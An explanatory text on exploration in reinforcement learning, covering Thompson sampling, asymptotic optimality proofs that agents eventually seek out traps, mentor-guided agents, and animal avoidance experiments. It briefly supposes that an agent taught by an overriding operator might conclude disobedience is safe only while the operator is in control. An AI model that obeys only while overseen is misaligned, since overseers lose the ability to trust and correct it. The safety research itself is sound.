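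Even without traps, Thompson sampling can lose far more reward in the short term than a Bayes-optimal policy. Suppose a bandit has 1,001 arms. The first always gives a reward of 0.99, one of the other 1,000 always gives 1, and the rest give nothing. The agent considers each of the 1,000 equally likely to be the best. With γ = 0.9, a Bayes-optimal agent always pulls the first arm, and its regret over 1,000 steps is 10. A Thompson agent never pulls the first arm, because some other arm is better under each of its hypotheses. It tries about 500 arms on average before it finds the best one. In general, with n uncertain arms and a sure reward of 1 − ε, the regret over n steps is about n/2 for Thompson sampling and εn for the Bayes-optimal agent.

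The figure of n/2 applies to an agent that makes a new draw after each failure. An agent that followed every draw for 29 steps would test only about 35 arms in 1,000 steps and earn almost nothing. The Bayes-optimal agent, however, loses 0.01 per step indefinitely, so an agent that redraws after each failure would overtake it after about 50,000 steps.

*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) notes a similar limit on the standard regret bounds for Thompson sampling. These bounds hold on average over the prior, so the method can still learn slowly in some hard environments. Later variants add optimism to handle those environments.

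### Exploring for information, or from optimism

Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, from 2013, adds bursts of exploration to a Bayes-optimal agent. The agent calculates how much it could expect to learn over the next horizon if it aimed only to learn. If that amount exceeds a threshold, it spends the horizon learning as much as it can. Otherwise it takes one Bayes-optimal step and checks again. The threshold shrinks to zero over time. BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal if the horizon grows slowly enough.

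An optimistic agent acts on the most favourable hypothesis that it hasn't ruled out. Peter Sunehag and Hutter showed that optimism can also make an agent asymptotically optimal. The table compares the four kinds of agent.

| Agent | Opens the right door when a pit has probability 0.7 | Departs from π under the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | Never | Not while it expects more than 0.01 from π |
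| Thompson sampling | With a 30% chance at each draw | With a chance of about 1% at each draw |
| BayesExp | Once the threshold is below 0.61 nats | Once the threshold is below 0.056 nats, or sooner |
| Optimistic | On the first morning | As soon as an ordinary environment promises more than π |

Each threshold is the amount of information the agent would gain by finding out whether the threat is true. The agent is already nearly sure about hell, so it expects to learn less from disobeying than from opening the door.

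If every hypothesis predicts a pit behind a door but the predicted depths differ, a Thompson agent has no reason to open the door. BayesExp may open it to find out how deep the pit is. BayesExp therefore learns to predict the results of actions that are not optimal under any hypothesis, which a Thompson agent may never learn to do.

### A maze with one dispenser

In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017) compared these agents in small simulated mazes. In the main experiment, a 10 × 10 grid contained one dispenser that gave a reward of 100 with probability 0.75 at every step the agent spent on it. Each step onto an empty tile gave a reward of −1, and bumping into a wall gave −10. The agent knew the layout but considered every possible location of the dispenser equally likely. Its planner looked six steps ahead, using 600 simulated futures, and γ was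 0.99.

Over 50 runs, Thompson sampling earned less reward on average than an approximately Bayes-optimal agent, and its results varied widely. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, reports that none of the Thompson runs found the dispenser in the first 50 steps.

One reason was that the agent committed to each hypothesis for too long. When it drew a hypothesis about the dispenser's location, it went there and waited until the next draw. Four steps without a reward would have been enough to reject the tile, since a real dispenser fails four times in a row only 0.4 per cent of the time. The other reason was that the agent planned only six steps ahead. If the drawn location was farther away than that, its plans couldn't reach the reward and it did nothing useful. Because the same number set both the planning horizon and the length of each commitment, correcting one problem made the other worse.

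The maze had no traps and the prior was uniform, so this experiment tested how fast the agents learn, not whether they can overcome a false fear. Aslanides tested that separately on the Bayes agent, using a prior that gave a high probability to traps on the neighbouring tiles. The agent expected a trap to bring a penalty of 5 per step forever, while the penalty for waiting in the corner was 1. It stayed in the corner for the whole simulation, although the maze had no traps. A Thompson agent with that prior would eventually have sampled a maze without traps.

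Thompson sampling came closer to the Bayes agent's performance when Aslanides and colleagues gave both agents 100 milliseconds per action and a planning horizon of ten steps. This happened because a Thompson agent plans in one environment at a time, while the Bayes agent plans in the whole mixture. Thompson sampling did much better than Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method, which explored by taking random actions and still had a negative average reward after 200 steps.

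A major reason for the method's popularity is that planning takes less computation. Arumugam and Griffiths (2025), in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, note that full Bayesian planning is often intractable even in the simplest classes of environments. They built a Thompson agent from three language models. One writes a plausible description of the world, one acts on that description, and one revises a written summary of what the agent knows and is still unsure about. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) describes this summary as giving up some statistical rigour to make the method tractable. The convergence theorem assumes an exact posterior, so it does not cover such an agent.

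### Posterior sampling with traps

Stronger guarantees for Thompson sampling usually depend on ruling out traps. In *Thompson Sampling for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Decision Processes*, Adelman, Keceli and Olivares Nadal (2024) prove that the expected gap in value shrinks exponentially fast and that the posterior weight of the truth tends to 1 with probability 1. They assume that there are finitely many hypotheses, that observations are informative enough to tell them apart, and that the process can move from any state to any region of the state space. The last assumption rules out hell and every other trap.

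*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) allows traps but gives the agent an advisor. The advisor never enters a trap and takes the best action with at least some small probability. The agent draws a hypothesis and follows that hypothesis's policy as usual, but first checks each action against every hypothesis that still has enough weight. If any of them implies that the advisor would never take that action, the agent lets the advisor act instead.

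At the two doors, an agent that draws the world without a pit wants to open the right door. The pit hypothesis still has a weight of 0.7, so the agent delegates the choice to the advisor. If the advisor opens the right door, the agent learns that it is safe. If there is a pit, the advisor always chooses the left door, so each left choice is evidence for the pit. Suppose that the advisor would open a safe right door 10 per cent of the time, and that the agent discards any hypothesis whose weight falls below 0.01. Once the advisor has chosen the left door 36 times in a row, the agent discards the world without a pit and stops asking. The advisor provides the safe test that the dogmatic agent lacked, because a single departure from π by an advisor known to avoid traps would refute the hypothesis that departing from π leads to hell.

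The agent needs little help relative to how far ahead it looks. If γ rises from 1 − 10⁻⁴ to 1 − 10⁻⁸, the agent looks 10,000 times as far ahead, but Kosoy's bound on the number of delegations grows only about tenfold. The bound on regret, as a share of the attainable value, also falls about tenfold. These results require finitely many hypotheses, states and actions, and the designer has to set the algorithm's parameters for a particular γ in advance.

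*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) removes the limit on the number of states and uses no prior or posterior. Its agent asks a mentor for help when a situation is unlike those it has seen before, on the assumption that what it learns in one state carries over to similar ones. The agent's average loss per step compared with the mentor tends to zero, and so does the share of steps on which it asks for help. Unlike asymptotic optimality, this standard counts falling into a trap as a failure if the mentor would have avoided it. The paper guarantees only that the agent approaches the mentor's performance, whereas Kosoy's agent can learn to do better than an advisor who seldom chooses the best action.

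## Agents that must try everything

A Thompson agent with no other source of evidence will eventually open a door even if it is 99 per cent sure there is a pit on the other side. Cohen and colleagues proved that other agents with similar guarantees have the same problem. If an agent is certain to become asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, and it keeps getting chances to destroy itself, it will eventually either destroy itself or lose the ability to do so.

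### Two standards of eventual success

Lattimore and Hutter defined two versions of asymptotic optimality, both based on the gap between the best value attainable from the agent's present position and the value of the agent's own policy. An agent is *strongly* asymptotically optimal if this gap tends to zero with probability 1 in every computable environment. The *weak* version replaces the gap with its average over time. AIXI fails to meet even the weak version.

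For example, suppose one arm of a bandit pays two-thirds of the time and the other pays one-third. A strongly optimal agent's chance of pulling the worse arm must tend to zero. A weakly optimal agent may still pull the worse arm 100 times in a row after 1,000 steps, 10,000 steps, 100,000 steps and so on, because the fraction of its steps spent on these pulls tends to zero.

Both standards are hard to meet. For any computable deterministic policy, there is an environment that computes the policy's next action and rewards every action except that one. Lattimore and Hutter also showed that, if the discount function is computable, no deterministic policy is strongly optimal, even an incomputable one. Some large rewards might appear only after a long experiment with low reward, so the agent would have to keep running such experiments, and its value at the start of each one would be well below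 the best attainable.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter avoided this problem in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) with an agent called Inq, which explores at random. Inq's chance of exploring at any step tends to zero, so its value approaches the best attainable, but it still runs long experiments occasionally. Inq is strongly optimal under geometric discounting.

### Always one more try

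The proof that such agents must try everything assumes that, in the true environment, the agent's value does not keep coming arbitrarily close to 1, the value of getting the maximum reward forever. Cohen and colleagues call this assumption *No Heaven*. The agent may still get the maximum reward infinitely often. With γ = 0.9, for example, a reward of 1 every other day is worth at most 0.53.

By the *try everything* lemma, a strongly optimal agent keeps trying every computable deterministic policy in every kind of situation that a program can recognise and that occurs infinitely often. For any number of steps m, the agent will, with probability 1, follow each such policy for m steps in a row from each such kind of situation infinitely often.

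Suppose an agent has pulled a lever 1,000 times without reward, will never pull it again, and now earns 0.8 at every step. A second environment is identical to the true one until the 1,001st pull, then gives a reward of 1 forever. Because the agent never makes that pull, its experience is the same in both environments. In the second, it could always get a value of 1 by pulling the lever, so its value stays 0.2 below the optimum. The second environment is computable, since a program only has to simulate the true one and count the pulls. The agent therefore isn't strongly optimal. The same argument works for any finite number of pulls, so a strongly optimal agent must pull the lever infinitely often.

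Cohen and colleagues extend this to longer routines one step at a time. Suppose the agent carries out the first nine steps of a ten-step routine infinitely often but completes the routine only 1,000 times. After the 1,000th completion, it still reaches the final step infinitely often but never takes it. An environment that rewards the 1,001st completion with heaven leads to the same contradiction.

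For a weakly optimal agent, the lemma covers only situations that occur *regularly*, meaning on a share of steps that doesn't fall towards zero. Missing an opportunity on every tenth step keeps the average gap above zero, but missing one only on steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on lets the average gap fall towards zero.

The environment in this proof is like the dogmatic prior's punishing environment, but with heaven in place of hell. Both are hypotheses that the agent can't refute by behaving as it currently does.

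A Bayes-optimal agent obeys the threat only if its prior gives the threat enough weight. Asymptotic optimality requires an agent to test the promise, however improbable, because the agent must succeed in every computable environment. Under this definition, an agent that ignores a true promise remains suboptimal forever, but one that follows a false promise into hell counts as optimal from then on. Lattimore and Hutter noted this when they introduced the two standards, and thought it seemed unavoidable for learning algorithms in environments with traps.

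### Destroyed or incapacitated

Cohen and colleagues call an event *accessible infinitely often* if the agent keeps returning to some recognisable situation from which it could cause the event. More precisely, there must be a computable policy that, when followed for k steps from that situation, causes the event with probability at least ε, for some fixed k and some fixed ε above zero.

The first theorem states that if a strongly optimal agent is in an environment without heaven, with probability 1 every event either happens or stops being accessible infinitely often. The second theorem is the same for weakly optimal agents, except that the situation must recur regularly.

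Both follow quickly from the lemma. Suppose a cliff path keeps turning up, and taking five steps towards the edge carries a 1 per cent chance of a fatal fall. The agent must take those five steps again and again. It has a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 such walks and a 0.004 per cent chance of surviving 1,000. If the path never stops turning up, the chance of surviving forever is zero.

The theorems hold for any event, so Cohen and colleagues don't have to define destruction. It could mean that all future rewards are 0, or that the agent's actions no longer affect what it observes. Neither definition is quite right, because an agent might copy itself to another machine before the original stops receiving anything, and some people would say it had survived.

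If destruction becomes inaccessible, Cohen and colleagues describe the agent as *incapacitated*. Even a pen gives a person the means of self-destruction, so an advanced agent in the real world that had no such means would have lost most of its powers. A chess program that can't destroy itself hasn't lost anything, though. The term fits less well if destruction is inaccessible only because someone has fenced off a cliff. The theorem doesn't distinguish that case from paralysis, and it gives no estimate of how long either outcome will take.

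Researchers already knew that agents designed for sublinear regret in ergodic environments fall into traps if there are any. Asymptotic optimality is a much weaker requirement, but it is still enough to lead an agent into a trap.

### Is it a defect to stop exploring?

The theorems bear on a disagreement in the online discussion that produced the "I am stupid" agent. One participant regards a dogmatic agent as "trapped in a bad epistemic state". An agent that keeps exploring and survives will learn the truth whatever programming language defines its prior. The participant accepts that an agent that explores everything would almost certainly kill itself, and so wants to find the minimum exploration needed. It might be easier to choose an exploration rate that works for ordinary priors than to ensure that ordinary priors lead to enough exploration.

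Another participant suggests a separate learning phase. An operator would override the agent's controls and make it act in various ways until it learned that disobedience doesn't lead to hell.

The commenter who described the "I am stupid" agent rejects both proposals. An agent guaranteed to learn the truth from any prior must try every course of action, including those that are probably fatal. Suppose two theories of physics fit all the evidence, and an experiment could distinguish them but would destroy the universe if the first were true. Whether to run the experiment has to depend on how probable the first theory is, and an exploration rate that ignores the prior can't reflect that probability.

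This commenter also doubts that a learning phase would be enough. A bad prior might give a large weight to the hypothesis that wonderful things will happen if the sun blows up, and nobody could refute that hypothesis during training. The commenter would instead use an ordinary expected-utility maximiser with a better prior than a merely universal one. With a good prior, the agent would explore the right amount without being forced to.

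If leaving the sun alone is worth 0.8, and blowing it up is worth 1 when the hypothesis is true and 0 otherwise, a Bayes-optimal agent blows it up only if it gives the hypothesis a weight above 0.8. An asymptotically optimal agent that keeps getting the opportunity will eventually blow it up, however small the weight.

The commenter's remedy depends on someone finding a better prior, but other participants deny that a single correct prior exists. The advocate of a learning phase adds that even an agent with a formula for the right prior couldn't work out all its consequences at once. At first it would effectively use a different prior, so it would still need time to learn.

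Cohen and colleagues are closer to the commenter who wants a better prior. One of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing a huge opportunity. AIXI may similarly decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk, which Cohen and colleagues say "seems like reasonable behavior" given their theorems.

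That defence would also cover the dogmatic agent, which likewise judges by its own prior that exploring isn't worth the risk. One forum participant observes that such caution would stop a person from experimenting with suicide but also from breaking a frightening taboo. In Cohen and colleagues' example of an agent that stops exploring, exploring poses no danger, and the agent would lose only a little by trying once more. The theorems are a strong argument against demanding success in every computable environment, but a designer can still reasonably judge that a particular agent explores too little.

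Cohen and colleagues also compare the problem to raising children. Parents try to keep a child's surroundings nearly ergodic, so that the child may break an arm but not a neck. By adulthood, the child should know enough to recognise which unknowns are too dangerous to investigate. Childhood resembles the proposed learning phase, except that parents limit the dangers instead of choosing the child's actions.

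### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions. Otherwise, it maximises expected reward under its own mixture. It has one prior over environments and another over the mentor's possible policies.

Mentee is more likely to defer when it expects to learn more from the mentor. It measures learning by the relative entropy between its beliefs after a stretch of mentoring and its beliefs before. Let G(m, k) be the information that Mentee expected, k steps ago, to gain from m steps of mentoring. Its probability of deferring is

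β = Σₘ Σₖ [1/(m²(m + 1))] × min(1, ηG(m, k)/m),

where m runs over all positive whole numbers, k runs from 0 to m − 1, and η is a constant that sets how readily Mentee defers. The weights add up to 1/2 for stretches of one step, 1/6 for two steps, 1/12 for three steps, and 1 for all lengths together. Including stretches that could have begun a few steps ago gives the mentor a chance to finish a long demonstration, because the probability of deferring doesn't collapse once the demonstration is under way.

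Cohen and colleagues prove that β, the probability that Mentee defers to its mentor, tends to zero. Mentee's priors have finite entropy, so it can expect to gain only a finite amount of information. If β kept returning to some fixed level above zero, the mentor would take over for informative stretches infinitely often, and the expected information gain would be infinite.

They also prove that Mentee's value is eventually at least that of the mentor's policy. Once Mentee expects to learn almost nothing from the mentor, it can accurately predict what would happen under the mentor's control. On-policy convergence makes its predictions about its own behaviour accurate too. If the mentor's policy were better by some fixed amount, Mentee would therefore detect the difference and change its behaviour. The proof requires that Mentee's hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's actual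 policy, and that its effective horizon stays bounded over time.

What Mentee learns depends on what the mentor does. In the original two-door example, if the mentor never opens the right door, Mentee may keep its false fear and stay at the left door forever. Mentee still meets its guarantee, because the mentor does no better.

Mentee can also still fall into a trap. If it gives the pit a probability of only 0.1, it will open the right door itself whenever it isn't deferring to the mentor. Cohen and colleagues say they don't guarantee its overall safety. Their performance guarantee compares Mentee with what the mentor could achieve from Mentee's current position, so it holds even after Mentee has fallen into the pit.

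The mentor therefore has to avoid whatever disaster the designer is worried about. An agent learning to fly could have a pilot as its mentor, and one learning surgery could have a surgeon. An existing program that is safe but mediocre would also work, since Mentee can learn to outperform it. If the mentor could recognise every dangerous action, having it veto only those actions might work better. But Cohen and colleagues think that in complex environments a mentor may avoid some dangerous sequences of actions only because they are unfamiliar, and would not recognise the danger if the agent proposed them.

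### A grid full of traps

Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a 10 × 10 grid. Dispensers at least five moves from the start gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. Each cell had a 20 per cent chance of containing a trap, which gave a reward of −30 at every step forever. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee considered 15¹⁰⁰ possible mentor policies, one for every way of choosing the permitted directions in each cell.

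Over 20 runs, Mentee earned a higher average reward than Thompson sampling, BayesExp, Inq and the mentor. The first three, which are asymptotically optimal, explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on 6.7 ± 2.5 per cent of steps, and this share fell only slowly. Its planning method also made it slow to return to a dispenser after the mentor had led it away.

The comparison didn't include a Bayes-optimal agent without a mentor, but the rule for risky tests implies what one would do. It could gain at most 0.75 per step and could lose 30, so it should step onto an unknown cell only if the probability of a trap is below 2.4 per cent. The agents' prior put that probability at 25 per cent. With this prior, a Bayes-optimal agent would stay where it was unless it had a safer way to learn about the neighbouring cells. Mentee got that information from the mentor's walks.

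This test was favourable to Mentee because the mentor knew about every trap and the agent's hypotheses included the mentor's exact policy. It shows that a mentor whose only skill is avoiding danger can be enough, but it doesn't show how well Mentee would do with a mentor who sometimes makes fatal mistakes.

### Counting the trap as a failure

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) later studied whether an agent with a mentor can avoid catastrophe while it is still learning, in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. They define the agent's performance as its chance of getting through all T steps without a catastrophe. The agent learns only by asking the mentor, and never observes how risky its own actions were. If the fraction of steps on which it asks tends to zero as T grows, in the worst case it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would certainly avoid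 one.

The proof divides the situations into many small sections, each with its own safe action, so an answer about one section doesn't help with the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. At least 9,000 sections remain unexplored, so the agent has to guess on about 900,000 steps and is wrong on about half of them. If each wrong guess has, on average, a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the agent's chance of avoiding one is about 1 in 77,000.

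Much stronger guarantees are possible if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that could be learned in a setting without catastrophes. The agent follows its best guess about the mentor's policy in familiar situations and asks for help in unfamiliar ones. Learning the policy limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and asking for help limits how dangerous each one can be. As T grows, the agent's total chance of catastrophe approaches the mentor's, and the fraction of steps on which it asks for help tends to zero.

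Plaut and colleagues later extended this method to the help-seeking agent from the last section, which also has to earn reward. By their measure, an agent that goes to hell on the first step while the mentor goes to heaven has a regret of T − 1 over T steps.

Their guarantee can take a very long time to become useful. Ignoring constants and logarithms, reducing the bounds on average regret and on the share of questions tenfold takes about 10,000 times as many steps if one number is enough to describe a situation, and about 10²² times as many if ten numbers are needed. The agent must also be able to measure exactly how similar a new situation is to earlier ones, which remains a major open problem in practice. Two spots on an X-ray that measure 3 mm and 3.1 mm usually carry similar risks of cancer, but if the risk jumped between those sizes, an agent that compared only size could make a dangerous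 mistake.

A mentor may not always be available. Plaut and colleagues suggest that an agent without one might learn caution from experiences that are bad but not catastrophic, as a person may take more care with food after serious food poisoning. Their model doesn't yet include this kind of learning.

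## Dogs that go on avoiding a shock that no longer comes

In the early 1950s the psychologists Richard Solomon, Leon Kamin and Lyman Wynne taught dogs to jump over a barrier to avoid an electric shock. They then switched the shock off for good, and the dogs kept jumping. A dog that always jumps in time has the same experience whether the shock is on or off, so its fear looks like a self-confirming belief. Unlike the dogmatic agent's fear of hell, the dog's fear came from shocks it had felt, and its belief was true until the experimenters switched the shock off.

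Later experiments only partly support this explanation. Forcing an animal to stay where it was once shocked often weakens its avoidance, as the explanation predicts. But many animals stop avoiding the place without being forced to stay there, and how long they take depends on things that have little to do with missing evidence.

### In the shuttle box

The apparatus, a *shuttle box*, had two compartments with metal grid floors, separated by a barrier low enough for the dog to jump. At the start of each trial, the lights over the dog's compartment went out and a gate above the barrier rose. Ten seconds later a shock came through the floor, just below the strength at which muscles lock, and it continued until the dog jumped to the other side. If the dog jumped within the ten seconds, the signal ended and no shock came.

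Most dogs began to jump in time after only a few shocks, and they soon jumped within a few seconds of the signal. The experimenters counted a dog as trained once it had avoided the shock ten times in a row. An animal ethics committee would be very unlikely to approve shocks this severe today.

Psychologists call the fading of a learned response *extinction*. To produce it, experimenters usually keep giving the signal without the shock and wait for the animal to stop responding. Melzack (1954), in *The Effects of Early Experience on the Emotional Responses to Pain*, reports that the dogs kept jumping throughout all 200 test trials without any change.

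Animals usually stop much sooner when their response doesn't affect what happens next. Wyrwicka (1980), in *Mechanisms of Motivation in Avoidance Behavior*, notes that animals that bend a leg at a signal for an unavoidable shock stop within a few sessions once the shocks end. Salivation at a signal for food disappears within several trials once the food stops coming. In both cases the animal notices the change whatever it does, whereas a dog in the shuttle box has to stay put to notice it.

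Solomon and his colleagues tried other ways to stop the jumping. They put a glass barrier in the dog's way, gave it a brief shock on the side it jumped to, or did both.

| Procedure | What the dog could learn | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shock off, dog free to jump | Nothing about staying, unless it jumped too late | Jumping continued for 200 trials |
| Glass barrier in the way | Staying is safe while the barrier is there | Dogs gave up jumping with the barrier in place, but not without it |
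| Shock for jumping | Jumping now hurts | Most dogs kept jumping, some of them faster |
| Barrier and shock for jumping | Both of these | Most dogs stopped |

A dog that expects a longer shock if it stays may have good reason to jump into a brief one. Punishment for jumping gives the dog no evidence about what would happen if it stayed. The faster jumps are harder to explain this way, because the dog had just learned that jumping was worse than before. Perhaps the new shocks also made the dog more afraid.

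### Fear, relief and expectation

Avoidance puzzled psychologists because a dog that jumps in time to avoid a shock gets no obvious reward, unlike a rat that presses a lever for food. In O. Hobart Mowrer's *two-factor theory*, from 1947, the reward is relief from fear. The animal first learns to fear the warning signal because a shock follows it, then learns to jump because jumping ends the signal and reduces the fear. Mowrer and Robert Lamoreaux had already found that animals learned avoidance more easily when their response ended the signal as well as preventing the shock.

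This explains how a dog learns to jump but makes it harder to see why the dog keeps jumping. If each signal without a shock weakens the fear a little, jumping should bring less and less relief until the dog stops.

In 1954 Solomon and Wynne proposed two additions to the theory. Under *conservation of anxiety*, a quick jump ends the signal before the dog becomes afraid, and the fear doesn't weaken because the dog hardly ever experiences it. If the dog slows down, it becomes afraid again, and its next jump brings enough relief to restore the habit. Under *partial irreversibility*, a fear learned from very painful shocks never disappears completely. Their evidence for this came from the physiologist W. Horsley Gantt, whose dogs' hearts still reacted to a signal months or even years after the last shock.

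Measurements of the dogs' fear conflicted with Mowrer's original theory. Melzack reports that about ten trials after training ended, their bodily fear reaction came after the jump, so a reduction in it couldn't have rewarded the jump. Most dogs kept jumping long after all signs of the reaction had disappeared. Dogs could also learn to avoid a shock after surgery or drugs had blocked the nerves that carry signals from the internal organs. Melzack concludes that reducing pain and anxiety contributes to avoidance but can't fully explain it.

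Martin Seligman and James Johnston offered a different explanation in 1973. In their *expectancy theory*, a trained dog that receives the signal expects no shock if it jumps and a shock if it stays, and it prefers no shock. Each expectation grows stronger when events confirm it and weaker when they contradict it. Fear is a separate reaction that can fade as the signal keeps coming without a shock, so the dog can become calm and still jump every time.

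After the experimenters switch off the shock, each jump confirms the dog's expectation that jumping will keep it from being shocked. As long as it keeps jumping, it doesn't test its expectation that staying will bring a shock. Like the government that feared low inflation, the dog has correct beliefs about what happens under the action it takes and wrong beliefs about the action it avoids.

Expectancy theory predicts that making the dog stay should end the avoidance, and that nothing else will contradict its belief about staying. Conservation of anxiety makes a similar prediction, because a dog that can't jump experiences the whole signal and its fear can fade. Forced-exposure experiments therefore can't by themselves show whether avoidance preserves a belief or a fear.

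### What a Bayesian dog would do

The two-door agent had always given some probability to there being no pit. But a dog that has been shocked can't reasonably believe that staying was always safe, so it has to consider that something may have changed.

Suppose a Bayesian dog thinks there is a 1 per cent chance on each trial that the shock stops for good. As long as it jumps, it sees the same thing whether or not the shock has stopped. Its probability that the shock is still on after n trials is therefore 0.99ⁿ, or 37 per cent after 100 trials and 13 per cent after 200. The dog becomes less sure of the shock without any evidence against it, because there has been more time for the shock to stop.

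If a shock is as bad as 100 jumps and the dog considers only the present trial, it should stay once the probability of a shock falls below 1 per cent. The table shows how many trials this takes under different assumptions.

| Believed chance per trial that the shock stops | Shock as bad as 10 jumps | Shock as bad as 100 jumps |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 230 trials | 459 trials |
| 0.1% | 2,302 trials | 4,603 trials |
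| 0 | Never | Never |

A dog that considered the future would usually try staying sooner, because one safe trial could spare it many later jumps. But 200 trials of steady jumping don't show that a dog would jump forever, or that it is being unreasonable. Only the last row resembles the dogmatic agent, which gives no useful weight to the possibility of hell closing. That row is also the closest equivalent to partial irreversibility.

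A dog may also correct its belief by accident. If it had a 1 per cent chance of jumping too late on each trial, it would have an 87 per cent chance of doing so at least once in 200 trials. If a shock had always followed a late jump before, a single late jump without one would be strong evidence that something had changed. But the trained dogs jumped with several seconds to spare, so their chance of jumping late was probably below 1 per cent.

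The calculation also accounts for the well-established effect, reported by Wyrwicka, that animals trained with stronger shocks take longer to stop avoiding. A stronger shock hurts more if the test goes wrong, so a Bayesian dog waits until it is surer that the shock has stopped before it tests.

Untested beliefs don't explain the effect of the warning time as easily. Avoidance also lasts longer when the interval between the signal and the shock is shorter. Wyrwicka notes that with a weak shock and a long interval, animals can stop avoiding after several signals without a shock. If animals persisted only because they lacked evidence, a short interval should, if anything, make the belief easier to correct, because a slightly slow animal would more often miss the deadline and find that nothing happened. The usual explanation is that a signal just before the shock produces stronger fear, so this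 finding fits a theory of conditioned fear better than one of untested beliefs.

### Making the animal stay

In *response prevention*, or *flooding*, the experimenter gives the signal but blocks the avoidance response. This forces the animal to carry out the test it would otherwise avoid. In a 1966 experiment, Morrie Baum kept rats for a few minutes on the grid where they had previously been shocked, and no shock came. Afterwards, they quickly stopped making the avoidance response.

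This is some of the best evidence for the parallel with self-confirming beliefs. The shock was off both before and during the treatment, and the treatment changed only whether the animal found that out.

Preventing the avoidance response doesn't always stop the avoidance. Wyrwicka cites a later study by Roberto Prado-Alcalá in which it sometimes worked only when combined with brain stimulation that produced a behaviour incompatible with avoidance. In the shuttle box, dogs that had stopped jumping with the glass barrier in place jumped again without it.

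A Bayesian dog might do the same. Suppose it assigns probability 0.90 to the shock still being on with or without the barrier, 0.05 to the shock being on except when the barrier is there, and 0.05 to the shock being off. If it sits through one full signal behind the barrier without a shock, it rules out the first hypothesis and assigns 0.5 to each of the other two. More trials behind the barrier don't help it tell those two apart. When the barrier is removed, the dog still expects a shock with probability 0.5 if it stays, so it has good reason to jump.

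A forced test therefore corrects a fear only if the learner believes the result will also hold when nobody is forcing it. The learning phase that a participant in the AIXI discussion proposed would have the same problem, because the agent might conclude that disobedience is safe only while the operator is in control.

Longer training can also make response prevention less effective. In *Prolonged avoidance training exacerbates OCD-like behaviors in a rodent model* (2020), rats spent either 8 or 20 days learning to avoid a shock by moving to a platform when they heard a tone. For the next four days, they heard the tone without a shock while a transparent barrier kept them off the platform.

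Freezing is a common sign of fear in rats, and both groups froze equally often at first. But the rats with 20 days of training were much slower to stop freezing, and they still froze more on the fourth day. They also pressed a bar less often, even between tones, which suggests that being unable to reach the platform had made them more anxious in general. When they could reach it again, they avoided more persistently.

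Twelve more days of successful avoidance should not make a Bayesian learner more certain of the shock. The rats could have become more certain if they sometimes reached the platform too late and were shocked again, or they could have learned that conditions seldom change. But these explanations don't obviously explain why two groups that began with equal fear learned at different rates from the same safe tones. Repetition may have built up a habit or a dependence on the platform as well as a belief.

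*A history of avoidance does not impact extinction learning in male rats* (2024) found no such harm from past avoidance itself. This is closer to what the Bayesian account predicts, because an animal that can no longer avoid the shock gets the same evidence as any other. Together, the two results suggest that avoidance mostly prevents learning while it is happening, and that how well the animal learns afterwards may depend on how much it has practised avoiding.

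### Ending the jump's reward

A. N. Bregadze and Elżbieta Fonberg independently found another effective way to end avoidance in dogs, which was to let the signal continue after the dog responded. In Fonberg's experiments, the signal stayed on until ten seconds after the dog's last response. The dogs completely stopped avoiding after four sessions, or 46 trials.

Wyrwicka considers this the most effective method and bases a theory on it. In this theory, the signal reminds the dog of the shock and makes it feel bad. The dog's response normally ends the signal, which makes the dog feel better. Every trial without a shock then strengthens the response instead of weakening it, because the dog is still rewarded with relief. If the signal continues after the response, the dog gets no relief and gives up responding, as it would give up pressing a lever that no longer produced food.

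Heart-rate measurements give this theory some support. Stefan Sołtysik and Maria Kowalska found that a dog's heart rate rose at a sound that had previously come before a shock, returned to normal when the dog responded and the sound stopped, and rose again at the next signal. These dogs were still reacting to the signal, unlike those Melzack describes, which kept jumping long after their bodily signs of fear had gone.

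But Fonberg's method also gave the dogs evidence about the shock. The signal stopped only after a dog had done nothing for ten seconds, so each trial ended with the dog hearing the signal, not responding, and not being shocked. In the expectancy theory, dogs keep avoiding the shock because they never have this experience. Fonberg's dogs may have stopped responding because it no longer helped, because they learned that staying still was safe, or both.

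The difference matters for the parallel with beliefs, because if relief keeps the animal responding, the animal doesn't need to believe anything about what would happen if it stayed. Its behaviour would still prevent it from finding out that the shock had stopped, but correcting its expectation might not be enough to change that behaviour.

### Avoidance that fades by itself

Some animals stop avoiding the shock without an experimenter's help. *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* (2018) describes rodents that first received unavoidable shocks about ten seconds after a light came on. The experimenters then gave the animals a way to escape and switched off the shocks at the same time. Over the next 20 trials, the rodents learned to escape faster. They kept escaping for many trials, but after 270 trials they were staying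 past the time when the shock used to come.

The beginning of this experiment fits the self-confirming account very well. Although these rodents had never successfully avoided a real shock, their new behaviour soon kept them from testing their old expectation. This protection didn't last through the end of the experiment.

The paper also gives a computer model that shows the same pattern. Its simulated animal passes through a series of states as time passes after the light, and it gets a shock at state 6. It can jump to the safe side from any earlier state, with a small penalty for jumping. The bad value of state 6 spreads back to the states before it, so the animal learns to jump. After the shock is removed, it keeps jumping for a while and then jumps less often.

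In models of this kind, the effort of jumping gradually leads the animal back to testing whether the shock still comes. A jump from state 4 prevents the shock just as well as a jump from state 1, so the animal loses nothing by waiting a little longer. If its choices also vary slightly at random, it will eventually reach state 6 and find that it is harmless. Making the jump harder should speed this up, while a response that takes almost no effort could last much longer.

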